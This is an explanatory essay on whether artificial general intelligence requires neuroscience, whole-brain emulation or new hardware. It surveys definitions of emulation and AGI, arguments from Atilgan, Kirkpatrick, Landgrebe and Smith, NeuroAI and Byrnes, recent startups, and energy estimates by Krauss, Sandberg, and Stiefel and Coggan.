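# Whether artificial general intelligence needs neuroscience or brain emulation, and what emulation would cost

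## What brain emulation is, and three questions about it

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal cause-and-effect workings at a chosen level of detail, and so behaves as the brain does for the same reasons. Nobody has built one of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goal. Some want to understand how perception and memory arise, and clinicians would like a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments. Others hope for artificial intelligence (AI) that works like the human mind, which might make it easier to align with human values.

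That last hope ties emulation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks people can do, at about their level or above. The human brain is the only thing everyone agrees can already do this, which raises the question of whether engineers have to copy it. Some researchers think they do, or that they must at least learn much more from neuroscience or build a new kind of computer first. Others think AGI is an engineering problem that can be solved with conventional chips, and that emulation is a slow, expensive detour.

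### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down, and when it passes a threshold the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond that runs down the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a junction with a tiny gap. The spike releases chemicals into the gap, and these make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

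Some synapses affect the receiving neuron more strongly than others, and their strength changes with use. Two neurons that repeatedly fire in close succession may become more strongly connected. New synapses also grow and old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and learning and memory depend on them. A copy of the wiring alone would therefore record a brain at only one moment. To make the copy learn, its builder would also need the rules by which the wiring changes.

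The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, by the usual estimate. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, which takes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10^14 to 10^15, or very roughly a thousand to ten thousand per neuron. In clinical recordings, neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

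Zanichelli and colleagues give those numbers, but the first, the neuron count, is less certain than its fame suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, a sample so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. It hardly matters for estimating the cost of an emulation, because the neuron estimates vary by less than a factor of two, while the synapse estimates vary by a factor of ten, and people disagree far more widely than that about how much work it takes to model each one.

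The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026). It makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, according to *The restless brain*. Performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5 per cent.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early technical roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal processes that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causal processes at a chosen level of detail.

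Their example is a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model would pick up the diarist's style and opinions, and could write a convincing new entry. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. Many different brains could have written the same pages, so no method of training on those pages alone could identify the right one.

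The same distinction applies in neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a deep neural network that researchers trained on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice. It predicts how individual neurons respond to films the mice had not seen before, without any data on how those neurons connect. They also describe a model of the fruit fly's brain that another team built from the connectome, the map of the fly's neurons and the synapses that join them. The mouse model is a simulation in the strict sense. The fly model goes some way towards emulation, though it leaves out much of the chemistry. Confusingly, people also use "brain simulation" for any running model of neural tissue, including both of these.

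Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation, on scales such as how much of the wiring comes from a real brain, whether the synapses change, and how finely the model divides time. How accurately the model predicts the real brain is measured separately, so an emulation can be less accurate than a simulation that falls short of the minimum. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

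### How deep the copy goes

The definition depends heavily on the phrase "at a chosen level of detail". Suppose a mouse hears a tone just before a mild shock several times and learns to freeze at the tone alone. Someone who wants to copy this has to decide how much detail to include.

- **Algorithms.** The model might be a single rule: after each trial, raise the expectation of a shock in proportion to how surprising the shock was. It contains no neurons.
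- **Circuits.** Here the model includes the neurons that respond to the tone, those that respond to the shock, and the synapses that grow stronger between them. Modellers often use point neurons at this level, each of which treats a whole cell as one unit with a few variables.
- **Cells.** Now the shape of the neuron matters, because two signals that land on the same branch of a dendrite can have a different effect from two that land far apart. A multi-compartment neuron captures this by dividing the cell into connected segments, each with its own electrical state.
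- **Molecules.** The model follows the receptor proteins, calcium ions and enzymes that do the strengthening.

The modelled mouse freezes in every case, but a deeper model is more likely to behave correctly in situations that nobody checked, such as under a drug or after a year's delay. A network of point neurons, for instance, may emulate the circuit but only simulate the cells, because it reproduces when they fire but not what causes them to fire.

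Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list features it might have to include besides neurons and synapses, including glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, and the signalling chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons behave. They regard the question as strictly empirical.

The choice also determines how much computing is needed, which modellers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as adding 2.5 and 3.1, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does in a second. Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2023, does 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s while drawing 21 megawatts of power, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. A person doing one operation a second would need about 53 billion years to match one second of Frontier's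 work.

The same paper calls rating a nervous system in FLOP/s "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". Neurons don't do decimal arithmetic, so estimates of "the brain's FLOP/s" describe the work a computer would do to run some model of the brain. Published figures differ by many orders of magnitude, largely because people have different models in mind.

### Three routes to AGI

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sorts the ways of reaching AGI by how closely they follow the brain. Engineered AI, which Eth calls "de novo", is AI that people design or train without trying to reproduce a brain; large language models are the main example today. Brain-inspired AI borrows the brain's algorithms or architecture but not its cellular detail. Eth calls this "neuromorphic", a word that now more often describes chips laid out like nervous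 tissue. Whole-brain emulation, for Eth, means scanning a particular person's brain, turning the scan into a model, and running that model.

The routes require different knowledge. Eth thinks the engineered route would succeed given good enough hardware and AI research, even without neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI requires conceptual understanding, because a designer has to know what a part of the brain is for before borrowing the idea. Emulation requires understanding the details, though a team could in principle get them right and still have little idea why the result was intelligent. In Eth's view, emulation presumably also takes more hardware, because it has to simulate so many details of how the brain works.

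The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes giving artificial neural networks "active dendrites", branches that do some processing of their own, to cut the energy the networks use to move data. This adds one idea from cell biology to an otherwise artificial system, so it counts as brain-inspired AI. But artificial neural networks themselves began as a crude model of real neurons, and language models count as engineered because their designers are no longer trying to match a brain. Eth also places a model of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. The choice of hardware is a separate question. Any of these systems could run on conventional chips or, at least in principle, on brain-like ones, so a person can think that AGI needs new hardware without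 thinking that it needs a copied brain.

### What counts as AGI

Whether AGI needs neuroscience or brain emulation depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight definitions in current use. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is reasonable, since automating labour also requires economic deployment, but the gap is surprisingly large for two such similar questions.

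Claims that AGI has already arrived are just as loose. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced its arrival in September 2026, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 review of Anthropic's newest model, concludes that AGI has "almost" arrived, under a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. That same month, after Anthropic's Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that machines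 still cannot fully master driving, which most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports.

The case for studying or copying the brain depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing computer work as well as experts do, engineered AI is nearly there and has copied very little from the brain. François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, a position described in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). By that definition, the brain looks much more worth studying, because it learns from far less data than a language model does. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which performs as well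 as we do, and treats the two as logically independent. Defining AGI as human-like makes some copying of the brain necessary by definition, so whether AGI needs it is no longer an open question.

The definition at the head of this section covers only human-level performance, not how the system works inside or whether it is conscious. That performance includes learning unfamiliar tasks, because people can do that. To meet this definition, a system needs less skill at any one task than under the "most experts, most tasks" standard, but it must have fewer gaps in what it can do. The definition resembles the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), under which an AI must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

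### Necessary, sufficient, cheapest

Even with the definition fixed, "does AGI need the brain?" combines at least three questions. Is copying the brain necessary for AGI? Would it be sufficient, so that a good enough copy would be an AGI? And is it the cheapest way to build one?

Suppose someone finds a mechanical watch and wants another device that keeps time. Copying it part by part will work, even if the copyist doesn't know what half the parts are for. Copying is therefore sufficient, but quartz watches show that it isn't necessary. Which approach is cheaper is a separate question, and the answer depends on how hard the gears are to measure and whether anyone has worked out how to make a quartz watch.

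People often confuse whether copying the brain would be enough for AGI with whether it is necessary. The fact that the brain is the only general intelligence we know of is a reason to think that copying it would suffice, but it doesn't show that AI has to work like a brain. Likewise, the success of engineered AI doesn't show that emulation could not work. If someone calculates that emulating a brain takes an enormous number of FLOP/s, that number is a minimum for AGI only if there is no other way to build it.

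Claims that AI needs neuroscience also vary in strength. Someone might think AI needs a few more ideas from neuroscience and still consider emulation absurdly excessive.

The claim that emulation would be sufficient for AGI looks the safest of the three, since a faithful emulation of a competent adult would think as well as that adult does. But it assumes that the modellers chose a detailed enough level and could get the data for it. Experts disagree, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, about whether emulating the brain alone is enough or the model must include the rest of the nervous system and the body. A smaller problem is that no single person can do everything that people can do, so one emulated person would fall short of AGI on a strict definition, at least until that person had learned more or the operators had emulated other people with different skills.

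How cheap emulation would be depends on two separate expenses, building the emulation and running it. Each brain needs to be scanned and mapped only once, but every copy of the emulation adds computing costs for as long as it runs.

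## The case that general intelligence needs neuroscience

Most people who say that AGI needs neuroscience want engineers to borrow more of the brain's principles, or to find the algorithm by which it learns. Few want to copy a brain cell by cell. A small group holds that only living tissue, or something physically equivalent to it, can think. All of them argue from the fact that the brain is the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts.

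### The only known example

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) call the brain the "only universally agreed-upon example" of intelligence, though not necessarily its upper limit. They draw the modest conclusion that models of the brain should be graded against real brains. They propose that a good model should match both an animal's behaviour and its neural activity as closely as one individual matches another.

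Other people want the fact to carry more weight. Written out, the argument from it goes like this:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. A copy that reproduced whatever makes the brain intelligent would be intelligent too.
3. So a good enough copy of the brain would be generally intelligent.

The argument does support the claim that copying would be sufficient, though the hard part is working out what "whatever" refers to. To show that copying is necessary, the argument would also need the premise that nothing that works differently could be generally intelligent, and a single example can't support that.

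Researchers can look to the brain for one solution, which matters a great deal when no other method is working. But the case for studying it gets weaker with each ability that engineered AI learns, unless someone can show that engineered AI can't learn the rest.

### Living tissue or its physical equal

Atilgan (2025) argues in *The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence* that general intelligence requires biology. In Atilgan's view, every current AI system uses learned numbers θ to turn an input x into a probability distribution P(y | x, θ) over possible outputs y, and adding parameters only improves the statistics. Atilgan claims that cognition needs sensory experience in a body, an identity that persists through time, bodily self-regulation (hunger, fatigue, hormones) and consciousness, and that all of these are properties of living electrochemical tissue.

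That leaves two routes to AGI. Engineers could wire artificial systems into living neurons so that each takes part in the other's computation, or they could physically rebuild the human nervous system, including its electrochemistry. A whole-brain emulation on an ordinary computer would not count, because Atilgan holds that a simulated neuron is not a neuron, just as simulated water is not wet.

The comparison with water is weaker than it seems, because a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums even though a simulated rainstorm wets nothing. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that an emulation of information processing can be the real thing. Consciousness may be more like rain than arithmetic, in which case simulating it would not produce it. But Atilgan explicitly places cognition in the process, not the output, so a machine with no inner life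 could fail this standard and still perform well enough to be an AGI.

One part of the argument does concern performance. Atilgan thinks that people can judge which problems matter, and how urgently, because they get tired, hungry and anxious, and calls this ability intrinsically biological. Someone could test that by giving software a long project with competing deadlines and too few resources. The argument doesn't show that the software would have to fail.

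Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that calculates as a person does with pen and paper, by reading a symbol, writing or erasing one, moving along and changing its internal state. Calculation is a small part of what mathematicians do and a smaller part of thinking. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons in the same terms. This required assuming that only all-or-nothing spikes matter, that a fixed number of active synapses triggers a spike, that any inhibition silences the cell completely, and that the wiring never changes.

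Biological research has contradicted most of this theory. Dendrites produce spikes of their own and release signalling chemicals, the order in which signals arrive matters, and glial cells, which the model left out, influence learning. Engineers have dropped some of the old assumptions, but a unit in most artificial networks still only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function. Kirkpatrick infers that AI built on this theory will lack whatever the theory left out, and suggests that a better theory would have to connect thinking to bodily movement.

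Simple units can still form a complex network, though. Kirkpatrick cites work in which an artificial network needed several hundred units to model the behaviour of one neuron. So a neuron does far more than a single unit, but enough units together can do much of what a neuron does.

Kirkpatrick's second argument is meant to show that no number of units would be enough. Kurt Gödel proved that if a mechanical procedure can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some true statements unprovable. Kirkpatrick holds that computers are confined to one such system, second-order arithmetic, while mathematicians can step outside it and invent a stronger one. The example is Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about branching diagrams that mathematicians prove in set theory and computers supposedly never could. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*,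 the physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that machines can never emulate some facets of human thinking.

This argument fails. A program can work with the axioms of set theory as easily as with those of arithmetic, and Kirkpatrick grants that a computer can check a proof in set theory. A machine that can check proofs can also find them, though very slowly, by generating every possible string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. It would eventually reach a proof of Kruskal's theorem. The example is also overstated, since the theorem can't be proved in certain weaker fragments of second-order arithmetic but can be proved in the full system. Gödel's limit applies to a set of axioms whoever uses it, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians are free of it.

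Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also believe that AGI would require a copy of the brain, and they conclude that AGI is impossible. According to Rapaport's account of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour. But they say the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on a long history and can't be averaged without losing information, and that even an approximate model will drift from reality exponentially fast. They therefore conclude that nobody can build the emulation.

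Rapaport rejects the first step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. AGI only has to be functionally equivalent to human intelligence, which covers a wide range, and a machine succeeds if it falls anywhere in that range, by any method. Rapaport also points out that they move from "no known mathematics can model this" to "no mathematics could". The second claim needs a proof, like Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, but Landgrebe and Smith instead cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

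Even if the drift happens as they describe, it matters less than they suppose. A weather model loses track of the real weather within a few weeks, but it still produces plausible weather. An emulation that drifted in the same way would be useless for predicting what a particular person will say next month, but it might still be a competent mind.

Landgrebe and Smith also called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and said that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation. Language models now do this routinely. By their own criterion, Landgrebe and Smith must either deny that these models have mastered language or accept that AGI is here.

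### What animals can do

NeuroAI, a research programme that looks to biological intelligence for principles that could improve AI, rests on a more moderate claim. Its best-known statement is *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by Zador, Escola and 25 colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They argue that animals have had more than 500 million years to get good at moving, perceiving and coping with surprises, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and, in the view of the roboticist Hans Moravec, works only because it rests on those older abilities. They conclude that most of the work of building general AI should lie in matching what animals do, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence should be considerably smaller.

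To measure progress, they propose an embodied Turing test. In Turing's original game, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates. They would compare each artificial animal with recordings of the real one's behaviour and use data on the real animal's nervous system to guide the design. *Bio-inspired AI* (2024) favours this test partly because people redefine the original one whenever a machine gets close to passing it.

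Being indistinguishable from an animal is a strange target for an engineer, since a robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail. The predicted order of events has also not held up, because language models can do advanced mathematics without first having matched the behavior of a mouse. Abstract thought evidently doesn't need a sensorimotor foundation, at least in a system that can learn from text written by humans, who have one.

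Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) update the programme in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which followed a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. They say that AI still handles the physical world badly, mostly stops learning after training, and uses too much energy and data. They think scaling alone is unlikely to fix any of these problems, and for each one they point to something that brains do differently.

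Their account of learning bears most directly on AGI. If developers keep training a network on new material alone, it can lose what it knew. On one influential theory, the brain avoids this with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores individual episodes after one or a few exposures, while the cortex changes slowly and picks up what many episodes have in common. During sleep the hippocampus replays recent episodes, and the cortex absorbs them gradually without losing older knowledge. Chemical signals such as dopamine and acetylcholine help control when synapses change and by how much. Engineers could build a similar pair of memory systems without modelling individual neural spikes.

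The same paper describes a related pattern in the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady as the head turns. The reflex acts in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses make it inaccurate, so the cerebellum detects the error, recalibrates the reflex over hours or days, and passes the corrected setting to a faster circuit. A robot could use the same arrangement, with a slow layer that learns and a fast layer that applies what the slow one has learned.

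These are good ideas, but a gap in what AI can do isn't by itself a reason to study brains, because engineers may close it by other means. Zador and colleagues themselves mention legged robots that have learned to cross natural terrain, and drones that race at champion level after reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). They also concede that scaling may well keep producing gains. They want other architectures to be ready when the present one stops improving, whether in three years or in fifteen. That is sensible insurance when nearly all the industry's money is on a single design, but it falls well short of showing that AGI is impossible without neuroscience.

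Researchers must also choose what to borrow from the brain. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that the greatest challenge is working out which details of its circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter for AI and which engineers can ignore. In *Can we accurately bridge neurobiology to brain-inspired AGI*, Deca, Barry and Chakrabarty (2024) want to unite neurobiology and machine learning in pursuit of AGI, but they admit that no framework yet exists for confirming or refuting findings across the two fields.

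### The algorithm without the cells

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would ignore nearly all of the brain's detail. His essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* starts by granting that the brain probably does many useful things in ways that are, for practical purposes, impossible to understand. Evolution uses whatever works. In 1996 Adrian Thompson published a circuit that an evolutionary search had designed on a reprogrammable chip. It used just 37 logic gates to do a job that seemed beyond them, exploited stray electrical effects, and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons have many more such side effects for evolution to exploit than logic gates do.

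Byrnes's biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons that control a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram, but after decades of recording and modelling they still can't fully explain how it works. Kirkpatrick recommends studying this circuit, and argues that silicon could never fully imitate it because one of its main functions is to physically chew food. Byrnes points out that the neurons produce a rhythm, which one line of Python can generate.

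Byrnes generalises from this that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and write ordinary code that does the same. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so those regularities must explain why the circuit is useful, however bizarre its mechanism. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, which he takes to be a fairly uniform learning machine that builds a predictive model of the world and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. He is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, because an instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499, in which case there would be no simple explanation of what it is for.

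He therefore reaches the odd conclusion that the main principles of human intelligence should be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. Researchers know which human abilities to aim for, but any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

Byrnes admits that some of this is gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. The lobster example also makes the job look easier than it is. A rhythm is easy to recognise, but an engineer would need a description of what the cortex computes, and nobody can write one yet.

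The essay makes a better case that AGI can use the brain's algorithm than that it must. Byrnes writes of copying or reinventing the algorithm, and someone could reinvent it without studying neuroscience. If the algorithm is defined as just a predictive model plus a way of choosing outputs that earn reward, the definition roughly fits a language model trained first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning. If the definition also includes continual learning, today's models mostly lack that, but someone would still have to show that AGI can't be reached by other means.

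### What AI took from neuroscience

If AI had a strong record of borrowing from neuroscience, that would be a reason to expect more. The record is more mixed than Zador and colleagues suggest at the start of their 2026 paper, where they claim that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience".

The clearest examples of AI borrowing from neuroscience are the oldest. McCulloch and Pitts modeled their artificial neuron on biological ones, and in the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt turned it into a machine that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found cells that respond to an edge in one exact place and others that respond to it anywhere within a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network from layers that imitated both kinds of cell, and LeCun developed the idea into modern convolutional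 networks.

Engineers also added an idea of their own to the convolutional network. They made it slide one small filter across the whole image, so it detects a vertical edge the same way everywhere. Each patch of cortex has its own synapses and no known way to copy its neighbour's. Engineers share the filter so the network has far fewer numbers to learn.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired it. Behaviour certainly did. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, grew out of psychologists' theories of conditioning and a mathematical technique called dynamic programming. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward to expect from each situation, and corrects it using the error

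δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When things go better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate for s goes up.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire more when a reward is unexpected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. This was nine years after Sutton's paper, so the algorithm helped explain the brain, not the other way round. Machine learning helped explain the brain again when neuroscientists reinterpreted dopamine using a newer method, which predicts the whole spread of possible rewards instead of the average.

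Attention is even more doubtful. In transformers, the networks behind language models, it lets a model weigh each part of its input by how relevant it is to the next step. In 2022, Zador and colleagues described attention as loosely inspired by the brain, while the 2026 paper says without qualification that it draws on a principle of the cortex. The mechanism does resemble that principle, but researchers introduced it to improve machine translation, and that goal alone is enough reason for an engineer to want it.

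Much of the rest draws little or nothing from the brain, including backpropagation (which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error), the shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable, the diffusion models that generate images, and the scaling laws that developers use to choose model size and the amount of training data. Borrowings have also become rarer, with few clear ones in the last fifteen years. AI researchers may have already taken the ideas from neuroscience that were easy to use, or they may have stopped looking, as Zador and colleagues believe. We can't tell which from the history.

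If the recent past is any guide, a modest investment in emulation research would speed up AI very little. Suppose that neuroscience now accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress, and that the world spends about $1.4 billion a year on the neuroscience that bears on computation. An extra $100 million for emulation research is about 7 per cent of that, so it would add 7 per cent of 3 per cent of a year's AI progress, or roughly 0.8 days. If the 3 and 7 per cent were instead 1 and 5, the gain would be 0.2 days, and if both were 10, it would be a little under four days.

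The calculation assumes that progress rises in proportion to spending and that emulation research is as useful to AI as other neuroscience of this kind. The 3 per cent is a judgement, based on how few recent advances came from neuroscience and how little the field spends compared with AI companies. It is also an average, and the most likely gain is nothing, with a small chance of a large one. The generous figure of 10 per cent follows from a one-in-five chance, each decade, of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years.

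### Who is paying for it now

Some investors are funding this approach. In June 2026 a start-up called Flourish raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, from backers including Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). Its founders are Thomas Reardon, who led work on neural interfaces at Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon vice-president. They promise a synthetic brain that keeps learning and runs on 50 watts or less.

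The company's method is close to what Byrnes recommends, but uses more microscopy. It is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, which it regards as the cortex's basic computing units, and hopes to move the mathematical principles it finds onto silicon chips. It is also designing a memory modelled on the hippocampus, so that an AI system could learn while in use.

bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026) reports that Flourish had no results to show in June. РБК-Україна's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* mentions research in which a network based on the fruit fly's nervous system was ten times as efficient as a transformer, but it doesn't specify the task or the measure, so the figure means very little. Flourish expects a full analogue of the human brain to take seven to ten years.

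The Biological Computing Co. (2026), a San Francisco start-up with $25 million in seed funding, is trying an approach closer to Atilgan's first route. It feeds images and video into living neurons, decodes their activity and passes the result to ordinary AI models. The company says this improves performance and cuts computing costs, but its launch announcement gives no figures for either.

LeCun is taking a different approach. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, announced in March 2026 that it had raised more than $1 billion, according to Exame's *Startup de ex-chefe de IA da Meta* (2026). That is about twice as much as Flourish raised. LeCun still agrees with his NeuroAI co-authors that language models are the wrong tool for understanding the physical world. His company plans to teach machines about it with video and spatial data, and expects to spend at least a year on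 research before its first applications.

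## The case that general intelligence needs new hardware

Flourish's promise of a brain that runs on 50 watts will appeal to people who think the problem with AI is its chips. Some of them say that conventional computers use too much energy, some that they cost too much to run, and a few that they have the wrong physics. The complaints about energy and cost may stop being true as chips and software improve, but better conventional chips won't help if thinking needs the brain's own physics.

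### Ten terawatts

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts at the efficiency of the time, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10^12 times more efficient, which is about 40 doublings. At one doubling every three years, that would take 120 years, and he thought it very unlikely that engineers could do it without changing the way computers compute.

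Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, worked backwards to find out how much computation this assumes. The world's computers then used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average. A watt is one joule per second, so

10^13 W ÷ (2.5 × 10^−8 J) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second

That is higher than most published estimates for the brain. The 25 nanojoules is also an average over many old machines. A good graphics card of the time, Nvidia's Titan X, used about 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. At that rate, Krauss's 10 terawatts would have fallen to 16 gigawatts without any of the 40 doublings.

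AI developers now use accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100 does up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt at 16-bit precision, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. The table repeats the calculation with each figure, first at the rate Krauss implied and then at 10^15 FLOP/s, a common estimate for the brain that counts roughly one operation for each signal crossing a synapse. It treats one operation as one FLOP, which is close enough for such a rough calculation.

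| Energy per operation | At 4 × 10^20 per second | At 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nanojoules (average computer, about 2015) | 10 terawatts | 25 megawatts |
| 0.04 nanojoules (Titan X) | 16 gigawatts | 40 kilowatts |
| 0.7 picojoules (H100) | 290 megawatts | 0.7 kilowatts |

Krauss's estimate of 10 terawatts has fallen to 290 megawatts, about 14 times what the Frontier supercomputer draws. If only 10^15 FLOP/s are needed, a single H100 at full load would be enough. *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (gu-log, 2026), summarising figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that 8-bit arithmetic per watt rose by 47 per cent from the H100's generation to the next, Blackwell, and by nearly 83 per cent from Blackwell to Rubin, a 2.7-fold increase in all.

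These are peak figures for the chips alone. In practice, chips are idle much of the time while data is moved, and cooling and networking need power too, so several kilowatts is more realistic than 0.7. The brain uses 20 watts, and in that sense Krauss was right that computers are far behind. But an AGI doesn't need to match the brain's efficiency, since five kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 50 cents an hour.

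The energy argument depends almost entirely on how much computation the brain does, or how much an AGI would need, and Krauss assumed a figure. Sandberg remarks that anyone who assumes a number of operations per second can get whatever energy requirement they want.

### From a mouse's cortex to a superintelligence

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, by the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, reaches a far larger number than Krauss did. They argue that the thermodynamics of computation makes superintelligence highly unlikely on current architectures. They don't think it impossible in principle, and suggest that engineers might get there with large organic molecules organised on the same principles as living cells. Their formula is

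E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the power of one brain (12 watts, by their estimate), f is how many times more efficient brains are than computers, G is the number of people the machine has to outthink, and s is the margin by which it must do so. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, and G at 8 billion, the population of the world.

The estimate then depends on f, which Stiefel and Coggan take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in close biological detail. Its supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million cortical neurons, and needed more than eight hours for each second of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts, which they give as 900 million times the power a real brain uses. (Dividing by 12 watts gives about 225 million, but a factor of four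 hardly matters here.) They multiply by another 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time, and arrive at f = 2.7 × 10^13. A superintelligence would then need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's total output. One that had to beat only one person would need about 10^15 watts, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Stiefel and Coggan's preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, counted 8 million people instead of 8 billion and used a different slowdown, and both its totals are about a hundred times lower. They would still be far too high to be practical if f were right.

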